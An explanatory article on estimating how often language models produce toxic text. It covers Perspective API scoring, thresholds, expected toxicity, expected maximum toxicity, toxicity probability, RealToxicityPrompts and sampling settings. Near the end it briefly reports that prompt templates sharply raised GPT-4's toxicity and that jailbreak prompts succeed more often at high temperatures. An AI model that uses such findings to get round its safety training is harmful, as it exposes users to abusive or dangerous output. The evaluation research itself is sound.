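# Estimating how often a language model produces toxic text with classifiers such as Perspective API

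## What toxic text is and how software scores it

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, insulting or hostile text that a model produces. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model many prompts, scoring each output with a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) and averaging the scores. The classifier they have used most is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

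### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the software picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the longer text. It repeats this until it reaches a special end marker or a length limit. The starting text is the prompt, and each text sampled for it is a generation. Chat assistants work the same way, with the user's question as part of the prompt and the answer as the generation.

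Because the software draws each word at random, the same prompt yields different generations. With the four probabilities above, two runs start with the same word only about one time in three (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33), and they can diverge at any later word. Under greedy decoding, the software instead always takes the most probable word, so an identical prompt gives an identical text. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers avoid greedy decoding with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Lowering a setting called temperature brings the random draw closer to greedy decoding. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the chance to 0.95.

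So a model may respond to the same prompt with toxic text on one try and not on another. If one generation in fifty is an insult, someone who tries the prompt once will probably see nothing wrong, but someone who tries it a hundred times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one insult. Each prompt has a distribution of possible generations, each with its own probability and toxicity score. Any single toxicity figure summarizes that distribution, and researchers can estimate it only by sampling repeatedly.

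### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw defines toxicity, in Perspective API's *How it Works*, as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The second half of that definition reflects the project's origins. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews and technical documents, traces it to a meeting between the developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The meeting convinced the developers that abuse makes people give up on conversations.

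The definition therefore concerns how readers react to a text, not whether it is true or legal. Researchers dispute parts of the definition, but Perspective bases its toxicity scores on it. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit language. Most research uses only the general toxicity score, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of the tool's use in research.

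### How a classifier learns to give a score

Developers collect comments, have people label them, and use an algorithm to find the rule for scoring comments that best reproduces the labels. Rieder and Skop describe how this labeling worked for Perspective's toxicity score. Online crowd workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and the developers merged their ratings into one label.

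Logistic regression, one of the simplest algorithms for the job, shows how labels become scores. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, work through a film review that the software has to classify as positive or negative. First it reduces the review to six numbers:

- 3 positive words
- 2 negative words
- 1 for the presence of "no"
- 3 pronouns such as "I" and "you"
- 0 for the absence of an exclamation mark
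- 4.19 for length, on a logarithmic scale

Each number has a weight, in this case 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7. The software multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results together with a constant of 0.1, and gets *z* = 0.833. Since *z* could be any number at all, a last formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For this review the result is 0.70, so the classifier puts the probability of a positive review at 70%.

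The weights are learned from the labelled examples. In the textbook's training example, every weight starts at zero, so the first score is 0.5 whatever the text contains. The first review has a positive label, so its score should be 1 and is 0.5 too low. The algorithm changes each weight by this error multiplied by the matching number from the review and by a small step of 0.1. The review has three positive words and two negative ones, so the weight for positive words rises to 0.15 and the weight for negative words to 0.10. The second change is in the wrong direction, because negative words should lower the score. Later reviews with many negative words and a negative label will bring that weight below zero.

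If the classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled toxic or not toxic, instead of on film reviews, it outputs a toxicity score. Perspective uses a neural network, which learns on its own which features of a text to use, but it is also trained on human labels and returns a number from 0 to 1.

Jigsaw intends the score as a probability. Its documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, gives the example "You are an idiot", for which a score of 0.8 would mean that eight in ten people find the comment toxic. The score therefore does not measure severity, and a mild insult that every reader recognises should score higher than a vicious one that half of them miss.

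### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Anyone who wants a yes or no from a classifier has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as toxic. The choice depends on the use. The commenting platform Coral uses a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator. Researchers who study language models have mostly followed *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which used 0.5.

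At any threshold, the classifier can make two kinds of error. One is a false positive, a harmless text that it flags as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. The cause was the training data. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that an audit found toxic labels on most of the training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender. A classifier trained on such labels will give a text a higher toxicity score just because it contains one of these terms.

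A false negative is a toxic text that the classifier fails to flag. Sarcasm is a common cause. Most readers would find the remark "You must have spent all of five minutes on this" rude when addressed to the writer of an article, yet no single word in it is rude. A 2021 comparison of Perspective's scores with human ratings of American news, quoted in the AI Incident Database, found that the scores could mislead when a news source expressed incivility through sarcasm.

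Raising the threshold removes some false positives but adds false negatives. The two errors need to be counted separately because accuracy alone is a poor measure when toxic text is rare. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a company that searches a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A classifier that never flags anything labels 99.99% of the tweets correctly but finds none of the 100.

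A score can also be wrong without crossing any threshold. When AlgorithmWatch tested the service for *Automated moderation tool from Google*, the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, and the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" scored 0.03. Both sentences count as non-toxic at a threshold of 0.5, so the difference only shows up if the scores are averaged.

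### From comment sections to language models

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017. *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* (Roberts, 2017) presented it as a tool for news sites and blogs, where it was meant to reduce the work of moderating comments. At the New York Times, which tested an early version, a team read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. Moderators could use the scores to sort the queue and work through it faster. The Times later tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*.

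A person was supposed to make the moderation decision. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw advised its users against fully automatic moderation because machine learning models will always make some mistakes.

Researchers began using toxicity classifiers on language models when they had more text than people could read. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each from models of the time, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made 2.5 million continuations per model. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 7,000 hours per model to read them. Perspective was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second.

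Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which use it mainly to evaluate language models. They attribute its wide use to price, convenience, Google's name and habit. Once well-known benchmarks relied on the tool, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too. In their view, it became the standard without anyone having shown that it was fit for the purpose.

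Errors matter more when a classifier is used for measurement instead of moderation, because nobody reads the text to catch them. A moderator who opens a flagged comment and finds it harmless can approve it, but in a measurement the mistake goes into the result.

Today many evaluators have a second language model score the text, following written instructions on what to look for. Jurafsky and Martin say such judges are now more common than human raters for subjective questions like this, and that using them for toxicity also spares people the distress of reading abuse. The rest of the procedure can stay the same.

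### A small worked example

The example below shows the whole measurement on two prompts with three generations each. The texts and scores are invented, and the last column gives an imagined human reader's verdict.

| Prompt | Generation | Toxicity score | 0.5 or more? | Toxic to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My view of your article is that | it explains the budget clearly. | 0.02 | no | no |
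| | only an idiot could have written it. | 0.84 | yes | yes |
| | you must have spent all of five minutes on it. | 0.20 | no | yes |
| Let me introduce myself: | I teach chemistry in Leeds. | 0.03 | no | no |
| | I am a gay man and I love gardening. | 0.60 | yes | no |
| | I moved here in May and know nobody yet. | 0.11 | no | no |

The six scores add up to 1.80, so their mean is 0.30. Two of the six, or 33%, reach the threshold. The two figures are close in this case, but the share changes only when a score crosses the threshold, while the mean changes with any score. If the gardener's score fell from 0.60 to 0.49, the share would halve to 17%, while the mean would fall only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the score of the "idiot" sentence rose from 0.84 to 0.99, the mean would rise slightly and the share would not change.

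The human reader also finds two toxic texts in six, so the classifier's total is correct, but only because one false positive happens to cancel one false negative. The classifier flags one generation for each prompt, whereas the reader objects to two for the first and none for the second. Someone comparing the prompts by the classifier's scores would wrongly conclude that they produce toxic text equally often.

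Even with a perfect classifier, the number of toxic texts could vary by chance from run to run. A second run would produce six new texts. If each has a one-in-three chance of being toxic, there is a 9% chance that none will be and a 10% chance that four or more will be.

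## Expected toxicity and the other quantities to estimate

Several statistics can summarize a model's toxicity scores in a single number, and their values for the same texts can differ by a factor of twenty. The simplest, expected toxicity, is the mean score over all prompts and generations. Two other common statistics, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, use only the highest score among several generations for each prompt.

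### Judging toxicity one text at a time

An average over single texts makes sense only if people or classifiers can judge each text by itself. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* that this is possible for toxicity but not for social bias. They call toxicity an "inherent" property because a reader can tell whether a text is toxic without seeing the model's other output. Social bias is a difference in how the model writes about demographic groups, so detecting it requires comparing texts.

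In one of their examples, one sentence describes a man known for his energy and another describes a woman known for her depressed mood. Neither sentence insults anyone, so a toxicity classifier should rate both as non-toxic. But a model that keeps writing cheerfully about men and gloomily about women is biased. Text can also be toxic without giving evidence of bias, as when an insult has nothing to do with any group.

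Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a benchmark that ran the same tests on 30 models. They treat bias as a property of many texts together and toxicity as "an instance-level property of text". They say that judging toxicity well requires context and clarity about who is judging, and admit that their own evaluation lacked both.

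"Inherent" therefore means only that the judgement needs no comparison between groups. Readers may still disagree about it, and it may depend on the prompt. For example, "Yes, obviously" is harmless on its own but an insult as the answer to "Is my brother stupid?" Yang and colleagues' notation allows for this, since their classifier takes both the prompt and the generation as input. In their bias experiments, however, they scored only the generation, to keep the wording of the prompts from affecting the result.

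### Deriving expected toxicity

Write *c* for a prompt and *x* for a generation. Three probabilities matter:

- *p*(*c*) is how often the prompt *c* comes up among the prompts of interest.
- *p*(*x* | *c*) is the chance that the model responds to *c* with the text *x*.
- *p*(toxic | *x*, *c*) is the chance that this text is toxic, for which the classifier's score stands in.

Multiplying the three and adding up the products over every possible prompt and text gives the probability that a random generation for a random prompt is toxic:

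*p*(toxic) = Σ *p*(*c*) · *p*(*x* | *c*) · *p*(toxic | *x*, *c*)

This is the expected toxicity. To estimate it, draw *M* prompts, have the model produce *N* generations for each, and average the scores:

expected toxicity ≈ (1/*M*) Σᵢ (1/*N*) Σⱼ *p*(toxic | *x*ᵢⱼ, *c*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th generation for the *i*-th prompt. The model's probabilities no longer appear in the formula because sampling already accounts for them. A text with a 10% chance of being generated will make up about 10% of the sample. Yang and colleagues derive this estimator in their appendix, but in the body of the paper they divide by the total number of generations. The two give the same result if every prompt has the same number of generations. Otherwise, dividing by the total gives more weight to prompts with more generations.

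The derivation starts with an error. It integrates *p*(*x* | toxic), the probability of a text given that it is toxic, over all texts. As written, that integral is 1 for every model, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. In an invented example, two models can each give three replies to a prompt, and a reply's score is the share of readers who find it toxic.

| Reply | Score | Model A: share of replies | Model A: share of toxic verdicts | Model B: share of replies | Model B: share of toxic verdicts |
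|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.01 | 90% | 20.9% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Curt | 0.20 | 8% | 37.2% | 30% | 24.5% |
| Insulting | 0.90 | 2% | 41.9% | 20% | 73.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shares of toxic verdicts correspond to *p*(*x* | toxic). They describe how the toxic verdicts are divided among kinds of text, and they add up to 100% for each model, so they don't measure how often toxic verdicts occur. Expected toxicity measures that frequency. It is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.043 for model A and 0.245 for model B.

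Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

*p*(*x*, *c* | toxic) = *p*(toxic | *x*, *c*) · *p*(*x* | *c*) · *p*(*c*) / *p*(toxic)

Summing both sides over all prompts and texts gives 1 on the left, so the products on the right must sum to *p*(toxic), the normalizer in the denominator. Yang and colleagues write a proportionality sign instead of dividing by *p*(toxic). This is fine for comparing texts from one model, since they share the same normalizer. But the normalizer differs between models, and it is the quantity that a toxicity measurement is meant to estimate. The omission does not affect their results, because the derivation still ends with the correct estimator for *p*(toxic).

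Expected toxicity depends on the prompts, the temperature and the classifier as well as the model. Changing the prompts changes *p*(*c*), changing the temperature changes *p*(*x* | *c*), and changing the classifier changes the scores. Expected toxicity is a mean score, and it is also a probability only if the scores are calibrated, which means that people judge about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 to be toxic, and likewise for other scores.

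### Counting texts instead of averaging scores

The toxic rate is the share of single generations that are toxic. If people judge the texts, each text counts as 0 or 1 and the toxic rate is the mean. If a classifier judges them, someone has to choose the threshold score at which a text counts as toxic. Liang and colleagues give an example with three generations, of which Perspective flags one, for a toxic rate of 1/3. The flagged text describes a politician's father as the "son of an immigrant grocer", which few readers would find rude.

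The mean score equals the toxic rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, a text that scores 0.3 counts as toxic at every threshold up to 0.3, which is 30% of the range. The toxic rate at any one threshold can still differ a lot from the mean score.

### The highest of *k* generations

Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how bad a model's output could get. They drew *k* = 25 generations for each prompt and kept only the highest score. With *s*ᵢⱼ for the score of the *j*-th generation for the *i*-th prompt, their two metrics are:

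expected maximum toxicity = (1/*M*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (1/*M*) × (number of prompts with maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5)

The first is the average of the highest scores. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one of the *k* generations reaches 0.5. Both remain in use with 25 generations, for instance in *UniDetox* (2025), which presents a method for making models less toxic and scores the texts mainly with Detoxify, a freely available classifier. The four quantities answer different questions:

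| Quantity | Question it answers | With more generations per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected toxicity | How toxic is a typical generation? | same expected value, less noise |
| Toxic rate | What share of generations is toxic? | same expected value, less noise |
| Expected maximum toxicity | How high will the highest of *k* scores be? | rises |
| Toxicity probability | How likely is at least one toxic text among *k*? | rises |

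The toxic rate is the probability that someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads one answer gets a toxic one. For a writing tool that displays three suggestions at once, the toxicity probability with *k* = 3 is more relevant, since one insult among the three is enough to offend. An operator can calculate the expected number of toxic answers in a million by multiplying the toxic rate by a million.

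Although both metrics come from the same highest scores, they can disagree. If the highest score is 0.49 for every prompt, expected maximum toxicity is 0.49 and toxicity probability is 0. If every highest score rises to 0.51, expected maximum toxicity rises only to 0.51, but toxicity probability rises to 1. For a toxicity probability of *T*, expected maximum toxicity lies between *T*/2 and (1 + *T*)/2. In *ToViLaG*, a study of models that turn images into text and text into images, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) object that researchers therefore have to report both metrics, which confuses readers when the two disagree.

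Their other main objection is that neither metric depends on how many of the *k* generations are toxic. A model that insults the user in 24 of 25 replies gets the same toxicity probability as one that does so in a single reply, and a similar expected maximum toxicity if the toxic replies have similar scores. Wang and colleagues propose a new metric that subtracts the toxic rate of the outputs from the toxic rate of the inputs and averages the difference over many thresholds. Because of the relation between toxic rates and mean scores, with enough thresholds this is the mean score of the inputs minus the expected toxicity of the outputs. Wang and colleagues say that the metric also takes the worst outputs into account, but those outputs affect it only through the mean.

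Despite its name, expected maximum toxicity is also a limited measure of the worst case. Perspective's scores do not measure severity, so the highest-scoring of 25 generations may not be the most vicious.

### Why both figures grow with *k*

Suppose that each generation for a prompt has a probability *p* of being toxic. The chance that one generation is not toxic is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *k* independent generations is toxic is (1 − *p*)^*k*. So the chance of at least one toxic generation is

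1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model writes something toxic once in fifty attempts (*p* = 0.02), its toxicity probability over *k* = 25 attempts is 1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40.

The toxicity probability also depends on how the toxic generations are spread over the prompts. If each generation has a 0.04 probability of being toxic for half the prompts and zero for the other half, the toxic rate is still 2%, but the toxicity probability falls to ½ × (1 − 0.96^25) = 0.32. The table gives the toxicity probability for three models with a toxic rate of 2%.

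| Generations per prompt (*k*) | Every prompt at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0 | A tenth at 20%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 9% |
| 25 | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 10% |

For a given toxic rate, toxicity probability is highest when all prompts are equally risky. A second or third toxic generation for the same prompt doesn't raise it, and such repeats are more common when the toxic texts cluster on a few prompts. As *k* grows, toxicity probability approaches the share of prompts that have some chance of a toxic generation, which is 50% in the third column and 10% in the last. Wang and colleagues state that it approaches 1, which is true only if every prompt has some chance of a toxic generation.

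Expected maximum toxicity also rises with *k*, since an extra generation can raise the highest score but never lower it. Take a prompt for which 98% of generations score 0.05 and 2% score 0.90. The mean score is 0.067 for any number of generations, while the expected maximum is 0.39 with 25 generations and 0.79 with 100. Gehman and colleagues observed this growth in 2020 when they generated text from five models without a prompt. The expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 generations for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

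Changing *k* can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of toxicity on every prompt, and another has a 10% chance on three prompts in ten and none on the rest. The second has the higher toxic rate, 3% against 2%. But with 25 generations per prompt, its toxicity probability is 28%, while the first model's is 40%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a similar reversal with real models, though they measured harmful answers to dangerous requests rather than toxicity. They sent 313 such requests to five models, up to 10,000 times each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept growing for all five models, and two of them swapped ranks after about 1,000 answers per request.

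Toxicity probabilities are comparable only at the same *k*, the number of generations per prompt. *Aya Model* (2024), which presents a multilingual language model, states that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both increase with *k*. Papers use different values of *k*. For example, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a test set in many languages, uses 10 instead of 25.

One table in the original study by Gehman and colleagues compares toxicity probabilities based on different numbers of generations. The study tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, and nearly all of them got 25 generations per prompt. PPLM, a method that steers the model while it writes, got only 10 because each generation took 14 seconds. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, 0.17, and the next lowest was 0.23, for a GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic text. With 25 generations,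 PPLM's figure could have been anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37, depending on how evenly its toxic generations were spread over the prompts, so the table doesn't show which of the two methods was better by this measure.

Classifier errors accumulate in the same way. If a model never writes anything toxic and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, the measured toxic rate is 2%, which is wrong but small. If the errors are independent across generations, the measured toxicity probability with 25 generations is about 40%.

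"Toxicity probability" is also easy to mistake for the probability that a single generation is toxic. Gehman and colleagues wrote that a higher value means the model generates toxicity more frequently, which is only loosely true. Some later papers use the name for other quantities. *CFL* (2023), which proposes a method for reducing toxicity, uses "toxicity prob" for the toxic rate, the share of single generations that score above 0.5. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average score over several outputs, which is expected toxicity. A reader who finds a "toxicity probability of 40%" in a paper therefore has to check the definition before judging how often the model is toxic.

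### What a mean can hide

Expected toxicity does not depend on *k*, but it can be the same for a model that occasionally produces very toxic text and one that never does. Suppose that one model's 1,000 generations all score 0.019, while another's score 0.01 in 990 cases and 0.91 in the other 10. Both have a mean of 0.019, even though the first model produced nothing that a reader would object to and the second produced ten texts that almost every reader would find toxic. With 25 generations per prompt, expected maximum toxicity is 0.019 for the first model and, if the ten toxic texts are spread at random, about 0.21 for the second.

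*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about choosing instructions for a chatbot. It distinguishes the loss, the score of a single text, from the risk, any summary of the scores over a whole population of texts. The mean is one such summary, but it doesn't show how far individual texts stray from it. Two alternatives from finance are value at risk, the score that a chosen share of texts stays below, and conditional value at risk, the average score of the texts beyond that point. Neither depends on *k*, because neither requires taking the highest score among *k* generations.

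In an example from Zollo and colleagues, an organization wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's generations score below 0.05. This requirement limits the value at risk, but the other 7.5% of generations could score anything up to 1. Conditional value at risk would take those scores into account.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, computed the mean and the conditional value at risk for a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 prompts. The mean score was about 0.003, and the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst tenth, was about 0.02. That tenth accounted for roughly three quarters of the mean, but its average is still very low because most of its texts are harmless too. For another model, Mistral-Nemo, Zhou's figures imply that only about one generation in 700 scored above 0.9. To capture these clearly toxic texts, a summary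 has to cover a much smaller share than the worst tenth or report the toxic rate at a high threshold such as 0.9.

Estimating the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly texts become rarer as the score rises, takes a great deal of data. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the model's input seemed to change the shape considerably. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about a thirtieth as large. The shape is hard to estimate partly because scores cannot exceed 1 and pile up just below it, which distorts the standard formulas.

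The choice of summary can also change which model looks best. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) ranked models by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others, and by methods that give weight to the worst results. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by nearly all the other methods. They compared the models on following instructions, not on toxicity, but the arithmetic is the same for any score.

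### Why few prompts favour the mean

Yang and colleagues nevertheless chose the mean when they tested models for bias. They had far fewer prompts than Gehman and colleagues, and they explain that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability varied too much to be useful with so few.

Their simplest test shows why. It used ten sentence openings, each with a version about a man and one about a woman, and sampled 100 generations per version. Each gender contributed 1,000 scores to the mean but only ten highest scores to the other two metrics. With ten prompts, toxicity probability can change only in steps of ten percentage points, so a single insult that appears by chance for one more prompt can raise it from, for example, 30% to 40%, and change the apparent gap between men and women by the same amount. If that insult scores 0.9, it raises the mean of 1,000 scores by less than 0.001.

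Averaging scores does not correct for a poor choice of prompts. A thousand scores from ten sentence openings give a precise estimate of the mean for those ten openings, but little information about how the model would respond to others. In a separate experiment on reducing toxicity, Yang and colleagues had 10,000 prompts with 25 generations each and returned to the two metrics based on the highest score.

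## Choosing prompts and sampling text from the model

An estimate of toxicity holds only for the prompts and sampling settings used to produce it. Liang and colleagues found that 15.7% of generations from YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model, were toxic after toxic prompts, compared with 2.8% after non-toxic ones. None of the models they tested produced toxic text in more than 0.6% of its news summaries. An evaluator who wants a single figure has to decide which prompts matter and how to sample, and readers need to know both choices to interpret the result.

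### Building RealToxicityPrompts

Many evaluations reuse RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. The sentences come from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers estimated that only 2.1% of the corpus's documents reach a Perspective score of 0.5, so they sampled sentences by score to include more toxic text than a random sample would. After dropping sentences shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, they drew 25,000 from each of four score ranges: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or more. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt.

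The four ranges refer to the scores of whole sentences, and the prompts alone score quite differently. When Gehman and colleagues scored the two halves of each sentence separately, 21,744 prompts scored at least 0.5 and 77,272 scored lower. The toxic part of a sentence is usually in only one half. About 50,000 of the original sentences scored as toxic, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the harmless beginnings of toxic sentences.

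Some prompts make toxic output more likely even when they are not toxic themselves. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of their unmodified models to produce at least one text with a score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic, but the innocuous ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of-". The non-toxic prompts in this test set are not equivalent to ordinary text, because they led GPT-2 to produce more toxic text than it did with no prompt. Its toxicity probability over 25 generations was 0.48 with them and 0.33 without a prompt.

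### Nucleus sampling and the results of 2020

For each prompt, Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 generations of up to 20 tokens, using a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. It then discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next token from those it kept.

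In the textbook example from the beginning, the next word is "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). The first two add up to 0.77 and the first three to 0.92, so the software keeps three words and drops "that". The new probabilities are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. A slur in place of "that" would have gone from an 8% chance to zero, and one in place of "all" from 44% to 48%. Nucleus sampling can therefore lower or raise a toxicity estimate, depending on how probable the toxic words are.

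The study covered five models, none trained to follow instructions. Users set the style of CTRL's text with a code, and the last row shows CTRL's results with the code for Wikipedia.

| Model (2020 results) | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
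| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Single generations from such models were toxic far less often than these toxicity probabilities might suggest. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, sampled one generation per non-toxic prompt from GPT-2, and about 4.2% scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, 25 generations per prompt would give a toxicity probability of 0.66. The 2020 value was lower, at 0.48, which suggests that toxic generations cluster on some of the prompts, although Surana and colleagues used only part of the prompt set and scored the texts years later.

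For the test without a prompt, Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from each model, giving it only the token that marks the beginning of a text. To estimate the expected maximum for *n* texts, they drew *n* of these texts' scores at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and recorded the highest. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results. This technique, called the bootstrap, takes much less computing than generating new texts for each repetition, which would require ten million texts for *n* = 10,000. For GPT-2 and *n* = 100, the expected maximum was 0.65.

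The bootstrap becomes unreliable as *n* approaches the size of the pool. With 10,000 draws from 10,000 texts, a sample misses the highest-scoring text 37% of the time, and no sample can contain a higher-scoring one. Newly generated texts could score higher, so the estimates for the largest values of *n* are probably too low.

The Wikipedia version of CTRL shows how much the prompt contributes to toxicity. Its expected maximum toxicity was clearly lower than that of the other models when it had no prompt, but it was nearly as toxic as they were when given prompts from the web.

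### Reweighting the prompts to match a real service

A test set with many toxic prompts is useful for finding toxic output, but its average does not describe a service whose users mostly write harmless prompts. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring the toxic rate separately for each range of prompt scores and then weighting the ranges by their share of the service's traffic:

toxic rate for the service = Σ (share of the service's prompts in the range) × (toxic rate in the range)

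In this invented example, the test set has equal numbers of prompts in each score range, while 3% of the prompts sent to the service score 0.5 or more. That 3% is between the shares of toxic documents that Gehman and colleagues estimated for two large web collections, 2.1% and 4.3%.

| Score of the prompt | Toxic rate of generations | Share of test set | Share of service's prompts | Contribution to service's rate |
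|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 1% | 25% | 90% | 0.90 points |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4% | 25% | 7% | 0.28 points |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 10% | 25% | 2% | 0.20 points |
| 0.75 or more | 20% | 25% | 1% | 0.20 points |
| Toxic rate overall | | 8.75% | 1.58% | |

The same model has a toxic rate of 8.75% on the test set and 1.58% in the service. More than half of the 1.58% comes from the lowest range, so an error there matters most. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore sample that range more heavily than an even split would. The same reweighting works for expected toxicity, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, because all three are averages over prompts.

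An evaluator using RealToxicityPrompts first has to regroup the prompts by their own toxicity scores, because the original ranges are based on scores for whole sentences and a service receives only the prompts.

Reweighting also assumes that prompts with similar scores lead to similar output, which is only loosely true. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-4's answers to 52,002 instructions of the kind users give chatbots and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the toxicity scores of prompt and answer. The mean score also differed by type of task, at 0.036 for creative writing and 0.018 for programming questions. For a chatbot, weighting by task as well as score should therefore bring the estimate closer to real use.

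### Temperature, number of generations and length

Temperature seems to affect the most toxic outputs more than the average. Zhang and colleagues varied GPT-4's temperature between 0 and 1 and found no clear trend in toxicity, but high temperatures tended to make very toxic answers more likely. This would raise expected maximum toxicity even where expected toxicity stays the same. At temperature 0, the two metrics are equal because every generation for a prompt is the same.

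The wording of the request can affect toxicity results far more than the sampling method. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compares four prompt templates on about 1,200 of the most toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Changing the template raised GPT-4's result under greedy decoding from 0.17 to 0.88, while switching from greedy decoding to random sampling changed the results by at most 0.03.

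Randomness in sampling may matter more when the prompts are designed to defeat a model's safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that on WildJailbreak, a set of such prompts, two models gave harmful answers much more often at temperatures above 0.8. That experiment counted successful attacks rather than scoring toxicity.

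Many published figures are not comparable, even when they use the same prompts, because these settings differ. Liang and colleagues sampled 5 generations per prompt at a temperature of 0.9, while Gehman and colleagues defined their metrics over 25 generations with nucleus sampling. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a paper on reducing toxicity, keeps the 25 generations and the 20 tokens but uses 5,000 of the prompts and a different classifier. It also samples from the 50 most probable tokens instead of a nucleus, which was the software library's default.

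Longer outputs can score higher because they have more room for an insult, or lower because they have more harmless words around it. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for insults with 20 prompts such as "Generate an insult using alliteration" and varied the requested length. Without an instruction on length, the answers averaged 20 words and had a mean toxicity score of 0.478. Asking for 100 words barely lowered the mean, to 0.463, but asking for 500 words lowered it to 0.382. The highest score also fell, from 0.892 for the shortest answers to 0.674 for the longest.

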